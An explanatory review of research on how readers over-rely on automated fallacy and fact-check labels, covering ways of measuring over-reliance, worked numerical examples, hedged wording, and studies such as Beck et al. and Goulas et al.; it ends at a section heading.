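The fallacies missing from the list may be the ones readers need help spotting. Nahar and colleagues found that people gave higher logic ratings to hasty generalisations and false dilemmas than to several other fallacies, which suggests that these two are harder to spot. *Iffy-Or-Not* leaves out hasty generalisation. Its developers acknowledge that people can often easily spot two of the fallacies it includes, personal attacks and appeals to emotion, without help. A reader who relies on the highlights could therefore get help with obvious fallacies but wrongly assume that unhighlighted text is free of subtler ones.

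### Why the checking stops

A label lets readers reach a conclusion without the effort of rereading a passage or looking up a claim. Nahar and colleagues draw on the heuristic-systematic model, according to which people fall back on quick cues, such as who wrote something, when a task is hard or they have little motivation. Their timing data fit this account. Participants who saw the tags "human" or "human with AI assistance" took 25 minutes and 5 seconds on average, compared with 28 minutes and 17 seconds for the other groups, a difference of about six seconds per comment. But readers who see nothing wrong with a comment also have less reason to linger on it, so missing the fallacy could have caused the shorter time, rather than the reverse.

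In the *Iffy-Or-Not* study, participants started an average of 4.06 searches with the extension and 2.89 without it, and they also looked at more search results with it. This seems to count against the idea that labels stop people from checking. Evidently, a tool that brings search closer to the text can get people to search more.

The 4.06 includes queries the extension suggested, however, and participants' searches on Google itself fell from 2.89 to 1.50. They opened 2.61 links from search results without the extension and 1.11 with it, plus 0.50 of the references behind its web summaries. They started more searches overall but opened fewer original pages. The summaries may have told them what they needed in the 15 minutes they had, but anyone who stops at a summary relies on the same software that produced the highlight.

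The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the labels. The highlights came with suggested queries and questions, and participants had instructions to use the extension's features in the thread where it was available. The increase in searching could have come entirely from the suggested queries. Highlights alone, which are closer to what a plain argument labeller provides, might leave searching unchanged or reduce it.

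Participants who reported enjoying effortful thinking less used the extension's features more (a correlation of −.59). One participant disliked the extension because it kept raising questions when they wanted "a simple answer". A bare label would probably have suited this person better, but readers who want a simple answer are also the most likely to take a label as a verdict. Whether readers check a label also depends on what they expect to gain from checking, which later experiments with AI explanations have examined.

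### Whether readers have to trust the software

Another explanation is that people accept automated labels because they believe machines are objective. This belief would be attractive on a heated thread, since the software has no personal stake in the dispute. *Iffy-Or-Not* may have encouraged it by calling the extension "AI-Checker" during the study, a name that suggests a tool for settling questions.

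According to *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), researchers have rarely studied the shortcuts people use to decide whether to follow a warning label, such as remembering a mistake the system made earlier. Nahar and colleagues' review of earlier work suggests that people's attitudes toward AI depend on what it is doing. People often think less of writing when they learn that AI was involved, but they may rely on AI, or even prefer it, when making a decision. A reader could therefore distrust a comment written by AI and still accept an AI's judgment of a comment written by a person.

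Labels can also influence people who don't trust their source. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. MIT Sloan reports that the warnings lowered belief in false headlines even among the quarter of participants who trusted fact-checkers least. The fact-checkers were people and the headlines they labeled were false, so the finding doesn't show that anyone followed a wrong automated label. But it suggests that a label doesn't need a reader's trust to have an effect.

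Scepticism in an interview is weak evidence that a reader would have rejected a wrong label. When the developers of the *Iffy-Or-Not* extension asked how its stated accuracy of 84% had affected participants' view of it, 13 of the 18 expressed some scepticism, four weren't concerned about accuracy, and one said it increased their trust. The developers suggest that over-reliance may therefore be less of a problem. But in experiments with automated credibility ratings, people have given up correct judgments of their own to follow wrong ratings, and Skitka's participants underrated their aid and still followed most of its wrong directives.

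## How over-reliance on a label is measured

To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know which labels are wrong and what each participant thought before seeing them. In the standard experiment, participants judge an item, see the software's label, and judge the item again. The researchers choose the items so that some labels are wrong.

Yao (2026), in *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, used this design with 25 short news items. Participants judged each item true or fake and rated their confidence. For 20 of the items, they then saw a classifier's answer, sometimes with highlighted words, before judging again. They judged the other five again without any AI advice, to measure how often people change their minds on a second look anyway.

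Yao deliberately used a high share of errors, with the classifier wrong about 10 of the 25 items. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used software that detected fake hotel reviews with 86% accuracy, but picked the reviews so that half the advice participants saw was wrong. At the software's normal error rate, an experiment would yield too few wrong labels to study. Even with the higher share, Yao's 70 participants made only 140 judgments per interface after seeing wrong advice. Even if these were independent, a rate near 60% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Raising the share of errors also means that overall accuracy in the experiment doesn't predict accuracy in ordinary use.

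Asking for a first judgment may also change how people treat the label, since they have already thought about the item. A browser extension that highlights text as the page loads gives readers no chance to judge the text first. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 asked for a judgment before giving the advice. Four studies, some of them among those 20, showed the advice together with the item. Showing both together is closer to how a highlight works, but researchers then need a separate group without labels to estimate what people would have thought on their own. To catch omission errors, they also need to include flawed passages that the tool leaves unmarked.

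### The formulas

Suppose a tool marks each of 100 passages as "fallacy" or "no fallacy" and gets 80 right. Readers working alone judge 60% of the passages correctly, both where the tool is right and where it is wrong. After seeing the labels, they follow 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones, where following a label means giving a final judgment that matches it. If nobody abandons a judgment that the label confirms, the results are:

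| | 80 right labels | 20 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment already matched the label | 48 | 8 |
| Reader switched to match the label | 24 | 6 |
| Reader kept a different judgment | 8 | 6 |

The switch rate measures how often the label wins when reader and software disagree:

switch rate = judgments changed to match the label / first judgments that differed from the label

Here it is 30/44, or 68%. It doesn't distinguish switching to a right label from switching to a wrong one. The most direct measure of over-reliance does:

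share of wrong labels followed = final judgments that match a wrong label / wrong labels shown

This is 14/20, or 70%. But in eight of the 14 cases, the readers had already made the same mistake without the tool. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out all cases in which the first judgment matched the advice, and use a pair of measures for the rest:

relative AI reliance = wrong first judgments corrected after right advice / wrong first judgments that met right advice

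relative self-reliance = correct first judgments kept after wrong advice / correct first judgments that met wrong advice

In the example, relative AI reliance is 24/32, or 75%, and relative self-reliance is 6/12, or 50%. Ideal readers would score 100% on both. Reporting only one can hide a trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), for instance, explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance, compared with explanations without examples.

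Both measures leave out cases where the reader's initial judgment already matches the label, so they miss increases in unwarranted confidence. For example, a reader who already suspects that a sound post is manipulative may become much more certain after a wrong label confirms the suspicion. Confidence ratings taken before and after the reader sees the label can detect this change.

Researchers also use "over-reliance" for different fractions, so percentages from two studies are comparable only if both use the same denominator. The 70% above counts every wrong label that readers ended up agreeing with. Counting only the correct first judgments that readers abandoned gives 6/12, or 50%. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that divides the same six harmful switches by all 44 initial disagreements, which gives 14%.

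For ratings on a scale, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) / (advice − first rating)

Suppose a reader rates the logic of a post at 70 out of 100, the tool rates it at 30, and the reader moves to 50. The weight of advice is the reader's change divided by the initial gap between the two ratings, here (50 − 70) / (30 − 70), or 0.5. A reader who ignores the tool scores 0, and one who adopts its rating scores 1. No particular score marks where a reader starts to count as following the advice, so *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) gives results for several cut-offs, including 0.01, which counts almost any movement, and 0.99, which counts only near-complete adoption.

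### Comparing three interfaces

Suppose the same 100 labels appear in three interfaces. The first shows them plainly, the second adds the same hedge to every label, and the third has a selective aid that makes readers doubt mainly the incorrect labels.

| | No hedge | Uniform hedge | Selective aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels followed | 90% | 75% | 88% |
| Wrong labels followed | 70% | 55% | 35% |
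| Accuracy of final judgments | 78% | 69% | 83% |
| Discrimination | 20 points | 20 points | 53 points |

In a yes/no task, readers are correct when they follow a right label or reject a wrong one. Without a hedge, they follow 90% of the 80 right labels and reject 30% of the 20 wrong ones, which gives 80 × 0.90 + 20 × 0.30 = 78 correct judgments out of 100.

The uniform hedge cuts over-reliance by 15 points, but it also makes readers reject more right labels. Because there are four times as many right labels as wrong ones, readers lose 12 correct answers and gain three. The hedge would still look like a success in a study that measured only over-reliance. Discrimination stays at 20 points, which is no better than readers manage alone, since their own judgments would match 60% of the right labels and 40% of the wrong ones.

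With the selective aid, readers score higher than both readers alone (60%) and the tool alone (80%). Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the combined score is higher than both.

A uniform hedge's effect on accuracy depends on how often the tool is right. If a share p of the labels are right, and a hedge lowers the follow rates for right and wrong labels by d points each, accuracy changes by d × (1 − 2p) points. With 80% of labels right, the 15-point drop lowers accuracy by nine points. With half of them right, as in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, it would leave accuracy unchanged. If only 35% were right, which is plausible for flags on a forum where fallacies are rare, accuracy would rise by 4.5 points. The same hedge can therefore appear to have no effect on accuracy in a laboratory, but lower it with a good tool or raise it with a bad one, without making readers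 any better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

Combined scores can also mislead in the other direction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But participants didn't override wrong advice more often, and the researchers warn against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

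Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how often people defer from whether they defer in the right cases. In the no-hedge example, readers who always chose correctly between their own judgment and the tool's would score 92, because both are wrong on only eight passages. The actual readers scored 78, which is 14 points lower. If they had switched the same number of times, 30, but in the best cases, they would have scored 90. So two of the 14 lost points come from how often they deferred, and the other 12 come from deferring in the wrong cases.

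Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered logic questions from a law-school admission test with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance. Participants did defer somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance much less than choosing the wrong questions on which to follow the AI.

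### What trust ratings miss

Trust questionnaires are easier to run than experiments with planted errors. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected ratings of trust, confidence or other impressions alongside behaviour. Such ratings can differ from behaviour, as Schemmer and colleagues show with the example of a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but still decide that the advice is the best option, or may trust the adviser but reject one recommendation.

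In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who rated their reliance on an AI system higher also followed its advice more often, with a correlation of .425. The ratings therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

Even if trust ratings correlated perfectly with how often readers follow labels, they wouldn't show how well readers distinguish right labels from wrong ones, because each rating is a single number for the whole tool. Two readers could both rate their trust at five out of seven and follow 90% of right labels, yet one might follow 70% of wrong labels and the other 20%.

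### The case for deferring to a better judge

All of these measures count following a wrong label as a mistake. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, state the usual standard, that people should follow a recommendation if and only if it is correct. But people don't know at the time which recommendations are correct. If the software is generally more accurate than they are, deferring to it seems rational, and calling a particular error "bias" seems to rely on hindsight.

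In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) object to judging reliance by whether the AI's advice turned out to be correct. They give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is uncertain, deferring to the AI is a good choice, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. They also imagine two identical loan applications, both of which the AI rates as unlikely to default. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the usual standard, accepting the AI's advice was appropriate for the first loan and inappropriate for the second, although nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge the strategy, and count reliance as appropriate whenever the AI should be expected to do better than the person.

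The invented example partly supports them. Readers who accepted all 100 labels would follow every wrong one, which is the worst possible over-reliance. But they would also be right 80% of the time, more often than readers using either the plain interface or the uniform hedge. Guo and colleagues analysed a real experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews and found that always following the AI would have beaten participants' actual performance under every interface in the analysis.

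What a person should expect from a label depends on the information they have. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera that sets its exposure automatically. The setting is usually right but can fail on snowy landscapes, so an experienced photographer who sees snow overrides it. The camera's general record was a good reason to rely on it until the photographer saw the snow. Similarly, someone who knows that a fallacy detector is right 80% of the time may have good reason to accept its labels in general. But if a passage plainly gives the evidence that was labeled as missing, they have a better reason to reject that label. Ignoring the evidence is a bias whether or not anyone later checks the answer. Jovchevski and colleagues likewise set the condition that contrary evidence must have been available.

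It is hard to show that a reader had enough information to reject a wrong label. A correct first judgment is weak evidence in a yes/no task. If readers know the answer for 20% of passages and guess on the rest, they will be right on 60%, and two thirds of their correct first judgments will be lucky guesses. It is sensible to give up a guess for the answer of a tool that is right 80% of the time, but doing so lowers a reader's relative self-reliance score when the tool is wrong. Confidence ratings help to separate knowledge from guesses. Researchers can also show the passage without a label to other people. If nearly all of them see that the reasoning is sound, the text gave a careful reader enough information to reject the label.

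Readers who accept every label may be acting sensibly, so following a wrong label is not always bias. This defense of accepting labels is weaker for argument labels than for evidence checkers, because readers can check an argument label by rereading the passage. Discrimination, the ability to tell correct labels from wrong ones, remains just as useful a measure, because an interface has not helped readers find the errors if they accept every label.

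### When experts dispute the right label

The formulas for over-reliance require a known correct answer, and trained annotators don't agree on one for many fallacies. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have developed these measures mostly on tasks with fixed answers and have hardly explored how to measure over-reliance on other tasks.

Researchers can measure how far a label moves people without knowing the correct answer. The weight of advice and the switch rate require only a first judgment, a label and a final judgment. A stronger method is to assign labels at random. For example, researchers could show one group the sentence "Think of the parents who will get that phone call" with the label "appeal to emotion", a second group the same sentence with "no fallacy found", and a third group the sentence alone. If 70% of the first group, 35% of the second and 50% of the third called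 it fallacious, the 35-point difference between the first two groups would be the effect of the labels, whether or not the sentence is fallacious.

Such a difference shows that the label influenced readers but doesn't by itself prove bias, since readers who believe the tool is competent have some reason to move towards its label. Researchers could remove that reason by telling readers that the label was chosen at random. Any remaining shift would be hard to defend as rational.

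In one version of Lai and Tan's experiment, the AI's answer came with randomly highlighted words as a placebo for a real explanation. Participants accepted the advice more often than when they saw the answer alone. Moral questions also lack known correct answers, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI advice swayed moral judgments even when the advice was inconsistent.

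Records of ordinary use can also show whether people question software output. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, had a language model classify users' replies to chatbot answers. Among 368,644 replies to claims or recommendations that could be checked, 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer, and the rest went on. The developer of an argument labeller could similarly count how often readers open an explanation or dismiss a label. But the chat records don't show whether users were right to object, or whether those who went on had checked the answer elsewhere.

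A label can also make readers' judgments less varied. Suppose that without a label, 50% of readers call a passage an appeal to emotion, 30% call it sound and 20% call it a false cause. The chance that two randomly chosen readers agree is 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.20², or 38%. If the label "appeal to emotion" changes the shares to 80%, 15% and 5%, the chance of agreement rises to about 67%.

More agreement isn't necessarily bad, because the label may have helped readers notice something they had missed. To check, researchers could give another group a different label that experts also consider defensible, such as "false cause". If each group converges on the label it saw, the agreement comes from the tool and is weak evidence about the passage. Similarly, annotators who see a model's label before choosing their own may reach a high kappa partly because they are following the same suggestion.

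## How often people follow wrong automated assessments

How often people follow wrong automated assessments varies widely. In the largest experiment below, people accepted 18% to 69% of wrong suggestions, depending on the kind of mistake. None of the studies tested deliberately wrong fallacy labels on arguments, so the nearest evidence comes from people judging claims and posts, and from people checking suggested labels or grades as work.

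### Judging claims and posts

Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling the Facts*, gave 34 university staff and students a smartwatch that buzzed when a video made a false claim and briefly showed why the claim was false. Each participant watched eight short clips with the watch and eight without it, and rated their belief in each claim before and after on a seven-point scale. They could pause and search the web at any time. The researchers scripted the watch to be right 87.5% of the time, which participants didn't know. When it was wrong, it either buzzed at a true claim or stayed silent on a false one.

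The watch helped overall. Average final belief in false claims was 2.38 with the watch and 3.92 without it, and final belief in true claims didn't differ significantly. But wrong buzzes lowered belief in true claims by about 1 point, whereas belief in true claims rose by about 1.5 points when the watch correctly stayed silent. Correct buzzes lowered belief in false claims by about 1.5 points, so participants seem to have followed wrong buzzes about as readily as right ones, though this evidence comes from only 31 ratings of a few claims.

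Gupta and colleagues also count the missed false claims as a sign of over-reliance, because participants didn't lower their belief in them. This is less convincing, because belief in false claims didn't fall without the watch either (it rose by 0.31 points), and belief in the missed claims barely changed. Participants apparently judged the missed claims much as they would have without help. An omission error would mean they judged them worse, though 14 ratings are too few to rule out a small effect of this kind. In interviews, some participants said they had waited for a buzz before judging a claim. One with a physics background noticed that the watch hadn't buzzed at a claim about a car powered by radio waves, and wondered why.

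A working version of the watch would probably make more mistakes. According to *Feeling-the-Facts*, the MIT Media Lab team's project page, their prototype reached the correct verdict on 77% of 125 fact-checked claims. The developers designed it to buzz only when it finds credible evidence against a claim that matters to the listener, so some of its mistakes should produce no buzz.

Automated help can also affect judgments after it ends. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI*, asked 31 people to rate the credibility of nine climate posts from −5 to 5. Participants rated three posts alone, three with ratings and explanations from ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three more alone. The average ratings were −1.20, −2.29 and −1.98, so most of the added scepticism remained.

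But every post had a misleading headline, so lower ratings were always better. The experiment therefore can't show whether participants had become better judges or only harsher ones, and Liu and colleagues say they don't treat the increased scepticism as improved calibration. More encouragingly, participants cited evidence more often in their written reasons after using the models. But no comparison group rated all nine posts without the models, so practice may explain some of the change. If scepticism also persists after people stop seeing argument labels, someone who turns off a fallacy detector might go on judging sound arguments too harshly.

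Concern about over-reliance on automated fact-checkers predates current models. *The Effects of Interactive AI Design on User Behavior* (2022) cites work by Nguyen and colleagues showing that people might trust a fact-checking model even when it is wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports that people also over-rely on language models when fact-checking.

### How one wrong label can spread through a thread

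On a forum, readers see other people's comments as well as the label, and some of those people have seen the same label. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, model what happens when readers judge a news story one after another. In their model, a judgment that is right with probability ρ carries evidence worth:

log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

Suppose readers are right 60% of the time on their own and the AI is right 80% of the time. The AI's judgment then carries as much weight as log(0.8/0.2) / log(0.6/0.4), or about 3.4, readers' impressions. The first reader should follow it even against their own impression. The second reader sees the AI's judgment and the first reader's agreement. That agreement adds no new information, so the second reader should also follow the AI. A whole thread can come to agree without using anyone's own impression, so nobody corrects the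 AI if it is wrong.

If the AI is less accurate than the readers, the first few readers act on their own impressions and can overturn either a wrong judgment or a right one.

Lu and colleagues then fitted the model to data from an earlier experiment on news stories, in which the AI was more accurate than the participants. The average participant gave the AI's judgment less weight than their own impression, but as much as three to six other people's judgments. Most participants gave the AI too little weight to follow it against their own impression, while a minority gave it so much that they followed it immediately.

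In simulations, relying too much on a weak AI did more harm than relying too little on a strong one. Overreliance is a particular concern with fallacy detectors because most of their flags could be wrong on a forum where fallacies are rare.

### Checking suggested labels as work

Much like readers of argument labels, annotators who review a model's suggestions see a passage and a category and decide whether the category fits. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers choose themes for excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. Some worked alone, and others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B. As in fallacy labelling, people working alone agreed with each other only to a low or medium degree.

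Annotators adopted the suggestions so often that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. They also reported more confidence in their work under most conditions. The suggestions didn't make them faster, although they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI didn't notably change their helpfulness ratings.

The experiment shows that the suggestions strongly influenced annotators, but it can't give a rate of over-reliance because the researchers didn't deliberately include wrong suggestions and had no agreed answer for each excerpt. Some suggestions may have reminded annotators of a theme they had overlooked.

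Even so, the influence can distort the datasets that researchers use to test models. Schroeder and colleagues found that models scored significantly higher when the answer key came from annotators who had seen model suggestions. Majority voting can amplify the problem. Suppose 40% of annotators working alone would label a passage an appeal to emotion, and 60% would after seeing a model suggest that label. If the label needs votes from at least three of five annotators, the chance that the passage receives it rises from 32% to 68%.

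In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 crowd workers in the United States tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves and planted errors in four of the seven that counted towards the results.

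| Mistake in the suggested figure | Share of participants who accepted it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 18% |
| Figure from the wrong year or emissions category | about 23% |
| Figure that breaks the definitions given in the task | 69% |

Participants accepted about 33% of the wrong suggestions, assuming the four were one with wrong digits, one from the wrong year, one from the wrong category and one that broke the definitions. Overall accuracy was about 67%, which implies that they accepted only about 67% of the right suggestions, roughly 34 percentage points more than the wrong ones. The low acceptance of right suggestions came largely from one table, where 79% of participants rejected a correct figure because they didn't know a technical rule about counting emissions from electricity.

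Beck and colleagues had no group working without suggestions, so it's unclear how much of the 33% is due to automation bias. Someone who misunderstands the definitions could choose the wrong figure even without a suggestion.

Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This extra effort made them reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, but their accuracy was almost the same as that of the others (68% and 66%). An argument labeller that asks readers to explain why they dismiss a label might have the same effect.

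### Harsh and lenient errors

A fallacy label is a criticism, so it matters whether people accept unfair criticism from software more readily than unfair praise. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's five answers, already marked correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were correct and the student deserved an 8. In the lenient version, one answer was correct and the student deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the grade came from either a colleague or an algorithm.

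Every suggested grade was therefore wrong by three points, and teachers could work out the correct grade from the page. The table shows the average difference between the teachers' grades and the correct ones. For teachers who left the suggested grades unchanged, that difference would be 3 points.

| Suggested grade | From a colleague | From an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
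| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues found that attributing the harsh grade to an algorithm increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22%. Attributing the lenient grade to an algorithm had no statistically significant effect, but that estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval −0.63 to 0.41). When they analysed both versions together, however, the effect of the source differed significantly between the harsh and lenient grades.

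Teachers thus deferred more to an algorithm than to a colleague only when the suggested grade was too harsh. Their errors were still larger when it was too lenient, whatever the source. They may have been reluctant to give any student a 2, but no group graded without a suggestion, so we can't separate this reluctance from deference to the suggested 5.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness makes an algorithm look competent, and in their statistical analysis, perceived ability accounts for most of the effect in the harsh version. But teachers rated ability after grading, and they rated the algorithm as less able than the human colleague in both versions, though the difference was smaller when the grade was harsh. So a belief that algorithms grade better than people can't explain the result. Perhaps teachers who generally doubted the algorithm's judgment still took a low grade as a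 sign that it had detected a problem.

The smartwatch results also suggest that false alarms do more harm than missed errors, since wrong buzzes changed beliefs and silence mostly didn't. But silence is a weaker signal than a lenient grade, which explicitly overrates the work. Authorship tags had the opposite effect in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, where a reassuring tag made fallacious comments look better but none of the tags made sound comments look worse. This may be because a buzz, a low grade or a fallacy label directly criticises the content, while an authorship tag doesn't. If so, wrongly labelling a sound argument as fallacious is probably more harmful than leaving a fallacy unmarked. An explicit label such as "no fallacy found" could still mislead people as a lenient grade does.

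### Who follows wrong advice

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did. About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier. Those with favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions, while sceptics were more accurate overall but also rejected more correct ones. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a similar pattern in a classification task with biased AI advice, where people who accepted more of the wrong advice also tended to find the AI more helpful (a correlation of .43) and to trust AI more in healthcare (.35).

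The sceptics may have been more accurate partly because so many of the suggestions were wrong. If people followed right and wrong suggestions alike 10 percentage points less often, as with a uniform hedge, their accuracy would rise by 1.4 points when three of seven suggestions are right, but fall by 8 points when 90% are right.

Knowing where a system fails may be more useful than distrusting it in general. *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020) reports an experiment in which participants who were better at predicting a fake-news detector's output agreed with it more often (correlation .28) but also chose more credible news to share (.31). These correlations are modest, and people who know more about news might be better at both predicting the output and choosing credible news.

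The evidence on expertise is mixed. Goulas and colleagues found that an algorithm's harsh grade had a significantly larger effect than a colleague's among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. They found no clear difference between the two grades' effects among older teachers, science teachers, or those with less education or technical confidence. The confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap, so the differences between groups are uncertain. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 13 of 22 people checking articles based on data let AI make the first assessment and then decided for themselves. Participants who worked professionally with AI or data used AI as little as possible.

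These findings may be compatible. Being comfortable with technology doesn't make a teacher better at spotting a wrong grade, whereas data professionals can check a statistic themselves. The studies also measured different behaviour, since using AI less isn't the same as rejecting its mistakes. For argument labels, the relevant expertise is probably practice in analysing arguments, which none of these studies measured. The result for humanities teachers is a reason for caution because their usual grading, like evaluating arguments, depends more on judgment.

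Caring about a topic or being open-minded didn't noticeably change how much the smartwatch affected belief in false claims. But all the participants scored fairly high on open-mindedness, and most of the false claims had received correct buzzes, so the result provides little evidence about who resists a wrong buzz.

Difficulty had a large effect on how many errors Beck and colleagues' participants caught. They found most wrong digits but missed most violations of the definitions. But people can still follow wrong advice on an easy task. In an experiment reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants classified images by their mix of dark and light cells. They made almost no errors on most types of image, with or without AI. The AI gave biased advice on images with 40% of one shade and 60% of the other, and participants who saw that advice made more errors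 on those images than participants who didn't.

Time pressure probably increases over-reliance, but the evidence is indirect. Beck and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which people stayed closer to an AI's suggestion when they had less time. In Beck and colleagues' own data, time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. After adjustment for other characteristics, slower participants were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but they also rejected more right ones. Participants set their own pace, so the slower ones may have been more careful people. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators took longer with suggestions than without them and still adopted many of the suggestions.

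Beck and colleagues also tested two measures that might have made people more careful. Neither a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% nor starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three right ones had a meaningful effect. The second result seems to conflict with the finding that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err, but participants may not have recognised all three suggestions as wrong.

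### From factual judgments to judgments of reasoning

Many of Beck and colleagues' participants gave wrong answers even though they could check each wrong suggestion against the table and definitions on the screen. Many of the Greek teachers also gave wrong answers, even though they could see which answers were correct. Having the evidence in view evidently isn't enough to prevent such errors, so readers may also accept wrong argument labels that they could check against the text.

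How hard the evidence is to check seems to matter more. To spot wrong digits, readers only have to compare two numbers, but to spot a figure that breaks a definition, they have to understand the definition and apply it. Some argument labels are also easy to check. If software marks a post as "no evidence given" and the post contains accident figures, a reader only has to notice the figures. "Appeal to emotion" is harder to check because the reader has to decide whether the emotional language is inessential. Over-reliance on labels like this could therefore be closer to the 69% for broken definitions than to the 18% for wrong digits, though results from emissions tables can't establish a rate for arguments.

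Readers' opinions may also affect whether they follow a label. Presumably few of Beck and colleagues' participants cared which emissions figure was right, and Gupta and colleagues deliberately avoided political topics, but forum arguments are often about things readers care about. On the town forum, a supporter of the lower speed limit may reject a correct label on the resident's post, while an opponent may accept a wrong one because it suits their view. The average rate of over-reliance could then look moderate even if almost everyone on one side accepted the wrong label.

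Motivation also differs, because the annotators and teachers were asked to check the suggestions, while people scrolling through a forum were not. Forum readers may accept a label without rereading the sentence, but they may also ignore the label, which paid reviewers can't do.

There is no agreed standard for judging disputed labels, so a rate of over-reliance on them may not exist, and experiments like Schroeder and colleagues' can only measure how much the labels influence readers. For labels that trained annotators agree are wrong, researchers could measure over-reliance directly. They could attach these labels to sound arguments on contested topics and compare readers' judgments with judgments of the same arguments without labels. They would need readers from both sides of each dispute to separate deference to the software from agreement with its criticism.

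## Tentative wording and confidence levels on each label

On the town forum, the label could read "may be an appeal to emotion" instead of "appeal to emotion". This wording helps readers decide which labels to check only if it appears mainly on labels that are likely to be wrong, not on every label.

Suppose 80 of 100 labels are right, and the software hedges 15% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones:

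| | Right labels | Wrong labels | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| Unhedged | 68 | 8 | 89% |

More generally, if a share p of all labels are right, and the software hedges a share r of the right labels and w of the wrong ones, then:

share of hedged labels that are right = pr / [pr + (1 − p)w]

When r and w are equal, they cancel out and the result is p. A hedged label is then right 80% of the time, as often as a label with no hedge. This happens when the software hedges every label or adds hedges at random.

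A hedge that varies by label helps a reader with limited time choose which labels to check. The 24 hedged labels include 12 of the 20 wrong ones, whereas 24 labels picked at random would include about five. But the reader does have to check them. Someone who rejects every hedged label and accepts the rest follows 85% of the right labels and 40% of the wrong ones, a discrimination of 45 points. They still make only 80 correct judgments out of 100, the same as someone who accepts everything. If the reader instead rereads the hedged passages and judges 60% of them correctly, the total rises to about 82. If they judge 90% correctly, it rises to about 90.

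How often a hedged label is right also depends on the forum. If only 35% of the labels are right, which is plausible in a forum where fallacies are rare, then with the same hedging pattern, hedged labels would be right 12% of the time and unhedged labels 53% of the time. Readers should then reject the hedged labels outright and check the unhedged ones.

### Skeptik's uniform hedge

Fan and colleagues' news extension, Skeptik, introduces its flags with wording such as "This may be an example of...", and users can accept or dismiss each flag. The developers chose this wording because language models sometimes make convincing mistakes, and they wanted to leave the final judgment to the reader. The hedge is uniform because the wording doesn't depend on how likely a flag is to be right.

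Other parts of the interface are less tentative. The tags beside the article name the fallacy, so a reader who never opens the panel behind a tag may see only "hasty generalisation". Inside the panel, the first level of correction explains why the information is misleading, and the second offers evidence against it. Both are written as if the flag were right, although the reader has just seen "may be".

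Fan and colleagues asked 50 people in the United States to try a demonstration of Skeptik with three news articles and fill in a survey. On a five-point scale, participants rated the detection of fallacies 4.14, the annotations 4.21 and the corrections 4.00. Their answers to questions about the language model, including whether its results were trustworthy, averaged about 3.74. The study describes no group that saw the same flags without the hedge "may be", and no deliberately wrong flags. It therefore shows that people liked the interface, but not whether the hedge made anyone less likely to follow a wrong flag.

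The developers acknowledge that tentative wording isn't a sufficient safeguard. One of the five experts they interviewed found some of the model's annotations vague. Cautious wording can make an explanation too vague for readers to check.

### What hedges do to reliance

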